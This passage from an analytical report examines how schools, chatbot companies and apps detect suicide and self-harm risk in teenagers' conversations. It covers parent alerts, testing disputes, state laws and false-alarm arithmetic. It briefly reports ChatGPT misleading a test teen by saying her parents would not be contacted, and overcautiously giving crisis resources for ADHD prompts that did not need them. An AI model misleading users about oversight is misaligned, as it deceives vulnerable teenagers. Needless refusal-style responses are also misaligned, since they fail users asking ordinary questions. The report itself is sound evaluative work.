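Monitoring burdens some students more than others, partly because they do much more of their writing where the software can scan it. Of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined, 12 reported monitoring students around the clock, including outside school. A student with a personal laptop can avoid much of this, but a student from a poorer family may have only the school's. In the earlier example of a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, a student who writes 1,000 a month on a school device has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm that month. A student who writes only 200 of them on a school device and the rest on a personal laptop has an 18% chance. The student without a personal laptop is therefore over three times as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the software treats each message in the same way.

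Opting out may not be realistic for that student. Paige and colleagues found that families in many districts had to accept monitoring to use a school device, and those who refused had to provide their own computer.

Monitoring software may also flag some topics more than others. The essay in TIME cites reports that it flagged LGBTQ students' searches disproportionately. The essay also cites a 2023 study in which the programs consistently flagged content about race, gender and sexual orientation, including searches for Malcolm X and the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington. An alert about a search related to sexual orientation can reveal a student's sexuality to a teacher or parent before the student is ready to tell anyone, whether or not the alert was right about suicide risk.

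In another case, Gaggle reported a transgender 13-year-old who had written in a school assignment about a past suicide attempt and his later therapy. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against surveillance, says the alert alarmed school officials although he was not in crisis. The student said he had been trying to be open with his teacher. A monitor that can't tell a past attempt from a present one will make this mistake more often with students who have survived an attempt and are willing to write about it.

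Students of colour may face harsher consequences from the same alert. They already receive a disproportionate share of school discipline, and both Paige and colleagues and the American Academy of Pediatrics warn that alerts could bring more of them into contact with the police. One teacher told the RAND researchers that after an alert, the school suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of sending them to a counsellor. These risks are plausible and individual cases support them, but nobody appears to have published school monitors' false alarm rates by race or sexuality.

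To test for bias, researchers would need to compare how often the software flags harmless messages from each group of students and how often it misses real risk. A larger number of alerts about one group would not prove bias, because some of the extra alerts would be correct if students in that group are more often at risk. Researchers would also need to record what schools did after each alert, because two groups with identical error rates could still be treated differently.

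Speaking for vendors, Patterson and Bennett defended their products to Lurye as tools for early help. That answers a complaint about punishment, but they gave no error rates for different groups. Others argue that developers can correct biased software. Paige and colleagues reply that outsiders can't check this while companies keep secret how and when their systems raise alerts. Removing "gay" from a keyword list would be easy, but the software might then miss bullying that uses the word as an insult.

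In *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*, Adrian, Coifman and colleagues (2020) evaluated a system that monitored social media for suicide risk in a high school. Students and staff liked the idea of personalized help, but concerns about private messages and the prototype's limitations made them less enthusiastic about using the system widely. Monitoring conversations with AI companions would involve messages that are at least as private.

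## Alerts from chatbot companies and the laws behind them

A chatbot company can read both sides of a conversation and everything that came before it, so its alerts ought to be more accurate than those from a parents' app. Outsiders can't check this, because neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published an error rate for its alerts.

### How the alerts work

OpenAI can alert a parent only after the parent and the teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, and either can unlink the accounts at any time, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. If the teenager unlinks them, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop.

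When OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepted that this would cause some false alarms and argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said full-time employees review everything the software flags and the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt.

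The parent receives a short description of the concern, but no transcript. The alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute received in its tests also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened that evening or days before.

OpenAI has since added other kinds of alert. In July, it announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that it would notify parents when it deactivates a linked account over violent threats. It announced alerts about eating disorders in August and launched them on 10 September.

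Meta started its own alerts in July 2026, for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for conversations with Meta AI that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, and a person reviews every chat it flags. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta says it is using manual review while it improves its detection, so the review may not be permanent.

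Google appears to be preparing a similar feature for Gemini. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found unreleased text in the Google app telling children that Gemini would notify a parent about chats related to self-harm. They wondered whether this warning might stop some teenagers from mentioning their problems. Google doesn't seem to have launched the feature by early December.

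| | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Live since September 2025 | Live since July 2026 | Apparently in development |
| What families must set up | Linked ChatGPT accounts | Instagram supervision | Not announced |
| What leads to an alert | Serious concern about self-harm, signs of disordered eating, or deactivation over violence | Signs of suicide or self-harm, including ambiguous ones | Chats about hurting oneself |
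| Human review | Yes, for self-harm and disordered eating | Yes, for every flagged chat | Not announced |

Judging by these descriptions, Meta probably sends alerts in more doubtful cases than OpenAI, and so probably has more false alarms and fewer misses. Without figures from either company, this is a guess.

Human review raises precision because staff can discard obvious mistakes, such as a flagged song lyric. But it can only lower the share of real cases that reach parents. If the software flagged 80% of the situations that warrant an alert and reviewers forwarded 90% of those, parents would hear about 72% of all situations that warrant one (0.80 × 0.90).

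### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested how little it would take to set off one of OpenAI's alerts. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, its testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account. They posed as four invented teenagers. One was a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life, and another was a 13-year-old with a history of self-harm who wanted to hurt herself more severely. The other two, aged 16 and 17, had eating disorders.

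Some conversations lasted less than five minutes and others 15, 30 or 45 minutes. Two of the characters also had hour-long conversations. All the conversations were explicit from the first few exchanges, and none produced an alert. On one 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT said it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. This was misleading, because OpenAI's staff could have contacted them.

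The institute also counted alerts during its longer tests of how ChatGPT responds to mental health problems. The tests ran for weeks on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |

The two alerts before the launch, described at the start of this report, took three hours and three days. After the launch, one alert concerned suicide and self-harm and the other disordered eating. Both came within an hour of testing on those topics.

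The institute inferred from the two sets of tests that alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation an account has built up, not on how severe a particular message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then discloses a crisis for the first time may be no better protected than the new accounts were.

The institute's dates don't fit this explanation very well. Its post-launch testing began on 25 August and it dates the suicide alert to 28 August, so that account had at most four days of history unless testers had used it earlier. One of the earlier alerts came three hours after the first crisis-level message. That is also soon if alerts require a long pattern, although the account may already have had milder conversations about mental health.

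The new accounts were also all free, while the ones that produced alerts were paid. OpenAI has never said that paying affects alerts, and it would be a strange policy, but these tests can't rule it out.

### The dispute over linking

OpenAI explained the missing alerts by telling the institute that accounts must have been linked for about three hours before a parent can receive any, and it updated a help page to mention the wait. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said that "the bulk" of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

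There is a wait to link a parent's account to a teenager's because OpenAI checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting the teenager to the wrong adult, a company representative said in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The wait applies once, at linking, and not to each alert.

The institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation. Fowler (2026) adds in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, written for the institute, that failures occurred "well beyond that window".

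Neither gives the number of accounts that had been linked for long enough, and the value of the test depends heavily on that number. The table shows the probability that none of these accounts would produce an alert under two invented alert systems, assuming each account's result is independent of the others.

| Accounts linked for long enough | If OpenAI alerts parents in 50% of such cases | If OpenAI alerts parents in 90% of such cases |
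|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 4 | 6% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 0.4% | Almost zero |

Even two accounts would be fairly strong evidence against a system that nearly always works, but perhaps four or more would be needed to cast serious doubt on one that works half the time.

OpenAI didn't send alerts about eating disorders until 10 September, and the institute doesn't date every conversation, so some of its testing on that subject may have taken place before then. One example from a free account registered to a 16-year-old is from 17 September, so at least some of the testing on new accounts probably took place after those alerts began.

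Even if OpenAI's explanation accounted for every missing alert, parents would still have a problem. A parent is quite likely to link the accounts on the day they become worried, and could then unknowingly go several hours without alerts.

Both sides in this dispute have a stake in it. OpenAI is defending its product, and Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, campaigns for stricter protection of children. ABC News reports that Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies. That funding would be more likely to soften its criticism than sharpen it.

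### Why the missing alerts are not a miss rate

OpenAI alerts parents about situations, not individual messages, so one alert can cover a whole evening's conversation. Dividing the two later alerts by the 251 crisis-level prompts gives 0.8%, but this therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT misses more than 99% of crises.

Many of the 251 prompts also concerned problems that OpenAI's alerts don't cover, such as psychosis, mania and substance use, so an alert system could work exactly as OpenAI describes and still send nothing about them. Parents might reasonably want alerts about a child who hears voices, but that is an objection to OpenAI's choice of risks rather than to how well it detects them.

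Counting by situation doesn't give a useful rate either. The account tested after the launch raised two kinds of concern that the alerts cover, and the parent heard about both, but that is only one account. The new accounts are better evidence because there were more than a dozen. None of those linked for long enough produced an alert, but it isn't clear how many that was.

One alert per situation may also be too few if the situation gets worse. In the later test, OpenAI sent no further alerts on either topic, although the testers kept discussing suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. A parent who had talked to their child after the first alert might have taken the silence to mean that things had improved.

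Faster alerts are possible. When the institute evaluated unnamed AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and presumably a much smaller share of them are in distress, so the same policy would probably produce far more false alarms for each real crisis. The institute accepts that some difference is reasonable, but an hour of explicit conversation about suicide with no alert is harder to defend.

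Some teenagers aren't covered because they registered as adults. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They talked about middle school and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teen experience. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its age prediction relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, so a one-week test can't show that the accounts would never have been moved. Even after a correct prediction, a parent would get no alerts unless the parent's and teenager's accounts were linked.

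### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

A company can also detect a crisis and do too little about it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, quoted by Tech Policy Press, describes what OpenAI's moderation software had recorded.

| | Count |
|---|---:|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
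| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with confidence above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged with confidence above 90% | 23 |

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent messages to a human reviewer. The complaint says the company used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm.

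These are the parents' allegations, and a score of 90% doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that a message was serious. But a high threshold is a poor explanation for doing nothing. Even if OpenAI had ignored every flag below 90%, its staff would have had 23 messages to review over about seven months, which is a small workload for one user.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

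If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT did point Adam towards help, which suggests that the software repeatedly detected the risk. On either side's account, detection was not the main thing missing. OpenAI had no system for alerting parents at the time, and introduced one about five months after Adam's death.

When an explicit disclosure in the institute's tests produces no alert, the software may have missed it, or a reviewer may have read it and decided not to contact the parent. An outside tester can't tell which. A better classifier would fix only the software's mistakes. To show at which stage disclosures fail to lead to an alert, a company would have to publish how many conversations it flagged, reviewed and reported to parents.

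### What the laws require

Lawsuits over suicide and self-harm have also led to new laws. Hanson explains that in 2025 and 2026, nearly a dozen American states passed laws requiring operators of "companion chatbots" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. A company could meet this requirement, as Hanson describes it, without alerting parents.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. From July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Several other states require evidence-based methods, while Connecticut's SB 5 refers to "clinical best practices and expertise". Oregon's SB 1546 extends detection to self-harm "intent", which a company may have to infer if the user hasn't stated it outright.

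None of these laws requires a company to catch a particular share of disclosures or keep its false alarms below a limit, and none defines "evidence-based". Hanson knows of no highly accurate and scalable way to predict suicide or self-harm outside clinical settings, but a company could argue that it only has to recognise what users say, which is easier. It might cite the published tests of the lexicon by Bloom and colleagues and call a keyword list evidence-based. Another company might use an LLM judge with far fewer false alarms, and a regulator couldn't tell from that term alone whether either method was good enough.

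California's reports won't show how well chatbot companies' triggers detect risk, because a count of referrals includes mistaken ones and omits the risky messages that were missed. The hypothetical monitor at the start of this report raised 575 flags, of which 80 were correct, and missed 20 risky messages. A company that used it to decide when to refer users would report 575 referrals, and readers could not work out from that figure how many were correct or how many risky messages were missed.

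A higher count could mean worse performance. The psychiatrists in the ChatGPT tests judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. It also became less likely to provide some kinds of help on the 201 prompts that did need a resource.

| Share of the 201 prompts where ChatGPT: | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
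| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Fried reports that OpenAI responded that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. Both could be true, because the total can rise if more teenagers use ChatGPT or if it displays hotlines to more people who don't need them. The model may also have changed between the two tests, so the teen mode may not have caused the decline.

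Hanson argues that missed cases of passive ideation will make it hard for companies to produce accurate reports. That doesn't seem quite right for a report of referrals, since a company can count its referrals accurately however many people it misses. But the state would learn very little from that count about how well the company detects risk.

Hanson also suggests using human reviewers for cases that language models fail to detect. By the companies' own descriptions, reviewers at OpenAI and Meta see only conversations that software has already flagged. Having staff also read a sample of unflagged conversations could conflict with Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy law, which restrict what companies can do with inferences about a person's health, including a judgment that a teenager may be suicidal.

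State attorneys general generally enforce the chatbot laws. California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue, so a court may have to decide what counts as an evidence-based method before any regulator defines it. Attorneys general are already suing OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits, announced by eight states on 14 October, that accuse the company of various illegal practices.

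The detection duties apply to companies that operate chatbots. A company whose app only lets parents monitor the conversation doesn't operate a chatbot, so these laws don't appear to require it to use evidence-based methods or report anything, even if its app scans the same messages for the same signs of risk.

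## How many alerts would be right, and what should follow them

Without published error rates, parents can't know how many of a monitoring app's alerts will be right. The rates researchers have measured for other systems give a rough idea.

Suppose two monitors screen the same 100,000 conversations between teenagers and chatbots. One is a keyword list with 99% sensitivity and 91% specificity, as Swaminathan and colleagues reported for Cerebral's list. The other is an LLM judge with 100% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity, as in the Ash audit's random sample, where the judge wrongly flagged 5 of 594 harmless sessions.

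### Counting the alerts

At a base rate of 1%, as in the Ash sample, 100,000 conversations would include 1,000 risky ones and 99,000 harmless ones. The list would flag 99% of the risky ones (990) and 9% of the harmless ones (8,910), so its precision would be 990 / 9,900, or 10%. The judge would flag all 1,000 risky conversations and about 833 harmless ones (99,000 × 5/594), so its precision would be 1,000 / 1,833, or about 55%.

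Ash is a mental-health app, so a general chatbot probably has a lower base rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. Its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, gave figures for time spent, such as the daily average, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

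At 0.15%, there would be 150 risky conversations and 99,850 harmless ones. The same steps give the right-hand half of this table.

| | List, 1% | Judge, 1% | List, 0.15% | Judge, 0.15% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 990 | 1,000 | 149 | 150 |
| Misses | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False flags | 8,910 | 833 | 8,987 | 841 |
| Total flags | 9,900 | 1,833 | 9,136 | 991 |
| Precision | 10% | 55% | 1.6% | 15% |

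The number of false flags hardly changes with the base rate, because nearly all conversations are harmless either way. If each teenager had 50 conversations a month, the table would cover 2,000 families for one month. At the lower base rate, the average family would get an alert about once a week from the list and once every two months from the judge. About one in seven of the judge's alerts would be right.

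These figures illustrate scale but do not predict how any product would perform. Cerebral's list screened adult patients' messages to their care teams, the Ash judge screened whole sessions on a therapy app, and OpenAI counted users of all ages over a week. None of the three measured teenagers' conversations with AI companions, where violent or romantic role-play would probably cause more false alarms.

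OpenAI's 0.15% base rate covers only explicit planning or intent, while the Ash judge's definition of risk included any current suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Some of the judge's 841 "false" flags would therefore be real but less urgent disclosures, which many parents would want to hear about.

OpenAI's figure is uncertain too, because it comes from software that makes mistakes. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change it significantly. If the software caught every real case but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a true share of 0.10% would be measured as 0.15%. The share of conversations is probably lower than the share of users, since someone in crisis may also have unrelated conversations, such as asking for help with an essay. OpenAI estimates the share of messages at 0.05%, even counting implicit signs. At that base rate, the judge's precision would be about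 6%.

The Ash sample is also small, so the judge's specificity is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 98.1% to 99.7%. At a base rate of 0.15%, its precision could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%, even if it catches every real case. It may miss some, since the sample included only six.

### Setting the threshold

At the lower base rate, the list raises 60 false alarms for every correct flag, and the judge raises between five and six. Whether either is acceptable depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Swaminathan and colleagues used a formula for this when they set Cerebral's threshold:

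total cost = (false alarms × cost of a false alarm) + (misses × cost of a miss)

Cerebral's staff had decided that a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, flagging a message that has a probability p of being a real crisis has an expected harm of 1 − p, and ignoring it has an expected harm of 20p. Flagging does less expected harm whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. By that standard, the list's flags would be worth reading at a base rate of 1%, when 10% of them are right, but not at 0.15%, when only 1.6% are. The judge's flags would be worth reading at both rates.

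The 20-to-1 ratio suits a specialist who can dismiss a false alarm in a minute. A false alert to a parent does much more harm, because it can frighten the family, get the teenager's phone confiscated and teach the teenager to keep quiet. A miss can result in a death, although most don't, and a teenager who discloses something once may do so again the next day. If a miss were only five times as bad as a false alert, p would have to exceed 1/6, or about 17%, and even the judge's flags would fall slightly short at the lower base rate. So a monitor needs a low threshold for asking a trained person to look and a higher one for contacting a parent.

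The right threshold also depends on the type of risk. OpenAI accepts some false alarms about self-harm, but says its alerts about violent activity are deliberately narrow and not meant to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. That difference makes sense because some schools have quickly involved the police over a joke.

In practice, the number of reviewers may decide the threshold. That is why Stamatis and colleagues raised the judge's threshold from one flag to three during the Ash audit. The change seems to have done Ash's users little harm. In September, 318 sessions had received only one or two flags, and none turned out to involve an at-risk user who got no crisis resources. But this doesn't show how many disclosures an outside monitor would miss by making the same change.

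If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, then at a base rate of 0.15%, the list's flags would take about 760 hours to read and the judge's about 83. A vendor with one reviewer could just about manage the judge's flags. If 100 flags arrived each day and the staff could read 80, after ten days a new flag would have 200 others ahead of it and would wait two and a half days. Lowering the threshold could therefore raise the monitor's measured sensitivity but make it worse at helping anyone in time.

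Large companies can have this problem too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. This may not be the team that reviews alerts to parents.

Reviewing alerts in order of risk helps more than reviewing them in order of arrival. Swaminathan and colleagues note that Crisis Text Line used a model to cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. Sorting doesn't reduce the total work, though, and a teenager whom the model ranks too low will wait longer than before.

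### A monitor in stages

No single method is cheap, private and accurate enough to be the only basis for alerting a parent. A monitor could use several in turn, but each stage has drawbacks.

| Stage | Delay | Privacy | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide filter | Almost none | Little loss if it runs on the phone | Misses that no later stage can recover |
| LLM judge reading the whole conversation | Seconds or minutes | The text usually goes to another company | Fiction taken as fact, or scattered signs overlooked |
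| Question to the teenager | Until the teenager answers | Reveals that something is reading the chat | False denials, and jokes in reply |
| Human review | Minutes to a day or more | A stranger reads the conversation | Misjudgments and backlogs |
| Graded response | Depends on urgency | A parent or counsellor learns about it | The wrong level of response, or the wrong adult |

Using the keyword list to select which conversations the judge reviews might not improve precision. If the list and the judge made independent errors, the judge would wrongly flag only about 76 of the list's 8,987 false flags, and precision at the lower base rate would rise to 66%. But they probably make many of the same errors, because the judge can also wrongly flag a horror story that contains listed words. If the list matched all 841 conversations that the judge wrongly flags, precision would stay at about 15%.

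The better reason to start with a list is privacy. A list that ran on the phone would keep about 91% of the conversations there. However, the list that Bloom and colleagues tested on teenagers' phones caught only 86% of suicide-related entries. At that rate, 21 of the 150 risky conversations would never reach the judge. A family that cared more about missing risky conversations than about privacy might reasonably skip the list and send every conversation to the judge.

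The judge needs to see the earlier conversation as well as the flagged message. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that signals of risk can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", and called recognising them a long-term challenge. If the filter passed on only the matching message, the judge would lose most of its advantage over keyword matching.

Some American schools already use the third stage, asking the teenager. The chatbot described in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* screens everything students type for signs of self-harm, thoughts of suicide or of killing someone, abuse and harassment. When it detects possible risk, it tells the student it is concerned about serious harm and asks, "did I get that right?"

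A student who says yes chooses from four explanations: thoughts of hurting themselves, thoughts of hurting someone else, fear that someone will hurt them, or another person who needs help. A keyword list usually can't make these distinctions. The chatbot then asks about severity, for example with the Columbia scale, directs the student to a hotline such as 988, and helps them write a safety plan. Meanwhile, the system automatically emails and texts school staff. If the student says no, one of Alongside's clinical staff reads the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm.

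That last step is essential because students know that Alongside keeps their chats confidential unless they reveal a risk of harm, abuse or harassment, which gives a frightened student a reason to say no. The published evaluation measured changes in students' distress, not the accuracy of the flags, so it can't show how often students deny a real risk.

An invented example shows how the question could help. Start with the judge's 991 flags at the lower base rate. Suppose 70% of the teenagers who are at risk confirm it, and 2% of the others say yes as a joke.

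| | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Say yes | 105 | 17 | 86% |
| Say no | 45 | 824 | 5% |

Staff could respond to the 122 confirmations immediately and be right most of the time. But 45 teenagers at risk would be among the 869 who said no, and each could wait up to a day for someone to read their chat. If a flagged message already states a plan for tonight, the monitor should send it directly to a reviewer, whatever the teenager answers.

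Asking the question would also be harder for a third-party monitor than for Alongside, which is the chatbot the student is already talking to. A monitor usually can't write in the companion's chat, so it would have to send a notification that anyone holding the phone could read, and the question would come from software the teenager may not have chosen.

Human review can be fast when staff are waiting for flags. Cerebral's specialists usually assessed a flagged message in a minute or less. Most of the delay came from the software, which checked for new messages only every ten minutes. Cerebral's staff could also open the patient's medical record, whereas a reviewer at a parents' app might have only one side of a conversation.

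Trained reviewers also make mistakes, though perhaps not many. In the Ash audit, two psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 sessions, or 97%. The people who labelled Cerebral's messages agreed on about 93% of a random sample of 300. Both groups reviewed text from services where people talk about their mental health, so reviewers might agree less often on a teenager's fantasy role-play.

The response should then depend on what the reviewer finds. This scale is a suggestion, not a tested protocol.

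| What the review finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A joke, a story or homework | None |
| Passive thoughts, or past self-harm | Offer the teenager support and help with telling a parent, then check within a day that an adult knows |
| Active thoughts or current self-harm, with no immediate danger | Contact a parent the same day, with advice on what to say and what to lock away |
| A plan to act soon, or an attempt under way | Phone a parent at once, and call emergency services if danger is immediate or nobody answers |
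| Danger from someone at home | Contact a child-protection professional instead of the household |

A person should choose the level, since the software that Krishnan and colleagues tested graded severity poorly. Alongside's severity questions give school staff more information but don't determine whether the school is told about a confirmed risk. An automatic message sent to a school late on a Saturday may go unread until Monday unless someone is on duty.

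### The case for and against telling parents early

The best argument for an early alert is that a teenager may have told nobody but the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother knew about her anxiety and poor sleep, and first heard her use the word "depression" around Thanksgiving 2024. Rottenberg died at 29, so alerts for parents of teenagers would not have covered her. But in the survey of MMGuardian users, nearly a third of parents first learned of a possible risk from an alert. A parent who learns early has more time to find treatment or lock up medicines.

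An alert can also put a child in danger. If a teenager tells a companion chatbot that her stepfather hits her, a message to the family's account may reach the stepfather. An alert about a teenager who writes about being gay may go to a parent who would throw him out. The vendor can't tell whether a home is safe when a parent signs up, and a parent who hurts a child has a reason to want monitoring, so the reviewer needs somewhere other than the family to send a case. OpenAI's practice of sending a short description without a transcript also helps, provided the description doesn't reveal the secret.

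Lost trust is a more common worry. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024; not the team that studied MMGuardian) reports an October 2019 survey that asked Americans to rate their support for schools monitoring students' social media on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | People | Average support |
|---|---:|---:|
| Young adults aged 18 to 22 | 206 | 3.84 |
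| Parents | 205 | 4.91 |
| Teachers | 77 | 4.92 |
| School administrators | 41 | 4.76 |

The young adults also saw less benefit and more risk in monitoring than the other groups. Their average was close to the neutral midpoint of 4, but their views tended to be strongly for or strongly against. Some opponents feared that monitoring would erode trust between students and schools. Across the survey, people who weren't heterosexual were less supportive than those who were (4.01 versus 4.55).

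The survey is seven years old, and its young adults were 21 on average, so it gives only a rough idea of what a 14-year-old would think today. It also asked about software that scans public posts. Teenagers would presumably object more to a monitor that reads their private conversations with a companion chatbot.

The Alongside evaluation provides a little evidence from actual teenagers. Parents at five schools could stop their children from using the chatbot or sharing anonymised data with researchers, and none did. When the students were asked to share that data, only 55% agreed. The gap is partly due to the procedure, since parents had to act to refuse while students had to say yes. Still, a parent's consent is a poor guide to what a teenager would agree to.

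There is less evidence on how teenagers behave when they know someone is watching. Burke, Triplett and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, in which six in ten students said they would feel uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online if they knew they were being monitored. Students who feel uncomfortable may still speak, so this doesn't mean that monitoring would stop six in ten disclosures. The paper also cites a review of interview studies in which students thought that school cameras often moved risky behaviour to places with less monitoring, such as hallways and toilets. Teenagers could avoid a monitored chatbot more easily, by switching to another one.

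Such a move wouldn't show up in a monitor's measured sensitivity. Suppose 30% of teenagers at risk switched to an unwatched app. The judge would receive 105 of the 150 risky conversations and catch all of them, so its sensitivity would still be 100% in a test on the text it received, but only 70% across all 150. Some of the teenagers who switched might also have moved from a chatbot that offers crisis resources to one that doesn't.

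For most families, it is better to tell the teenager beforehand what the monitor reads, who sees it and what leads to an alert, even if the teenager then discloses less. The first alert usually reveals a secret monitor, at a moment when the teenager badly needs to trust someone. When danger is immediate, a parent should hear at once unless the parent is the danger. For less urgent disclosures, giving the teenager a day to raise the subject first seems worth the delay.

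### What a vendor should publish

When OpenAI launched its teen mode, Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* listed information the company hadn't disclosed, including how long notifications take to reach parents, how often the system fails to send one, and how many families have linked accounts. The institute warned that slow or unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety. Buyers should ask a third-party vendor for the same kind of information, along with how many alerts an average family receives each month and how many of those a reviewer checked first.

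The vendor should test its product on whole conversations with AI companions, including role-play, long chats and the companion's replies. If the product reads only the teenager's side on an iPhone, testers should give it only that side, but the people who label the conversations should see both. Otherwise, the test won't reveal the mistakes caused by the missing replies.

Testers also need to read a random sample of conversations that the monitor did not flag, as the clinicians did in the Ash audit. But the audit's 600 sessions are too few for a rare risk. The clinicians found no missed cases among the 589 sessions that the judge left unflagged. When testers find no misses in n conversations, a common rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n, which here is 0.5%. Across the roughly 99,000 unflagged conversations in the earlier example, that limit would allow about 500 misses.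 The lower base rate implies only 150 risky conversations in total, so testers would learn almost nothing from the sample about how many of them the judge had missed.

To show that the judge missed no more than 15 of the 150, testers would have to read about 20,000 unflagged conversations and find no misses. This would be expensive and require reading thousands of harmless private chats. A vendor could reduce the number by sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold, but it would still need some that scored near zero, because conversations in a private code would be among them. The teenagers should agree to take part, and the vendor should acknowledge that volunteers may differ from its other users.

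Vendors should report error rates separately for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, grooming and abuse, and for different ages and languages. Each group needs enough cases. If 5% of the 100,000 conversations were in Spanish, only seven or eight of the Spanish conversations would be risky at the lower base rate. A monitor that caught all seven could still have a true sensitivity as low as 59%. Vendors should publish the counts behind every percentage, the date of the test and the version of the software, and say which groups had too few cases to assess.
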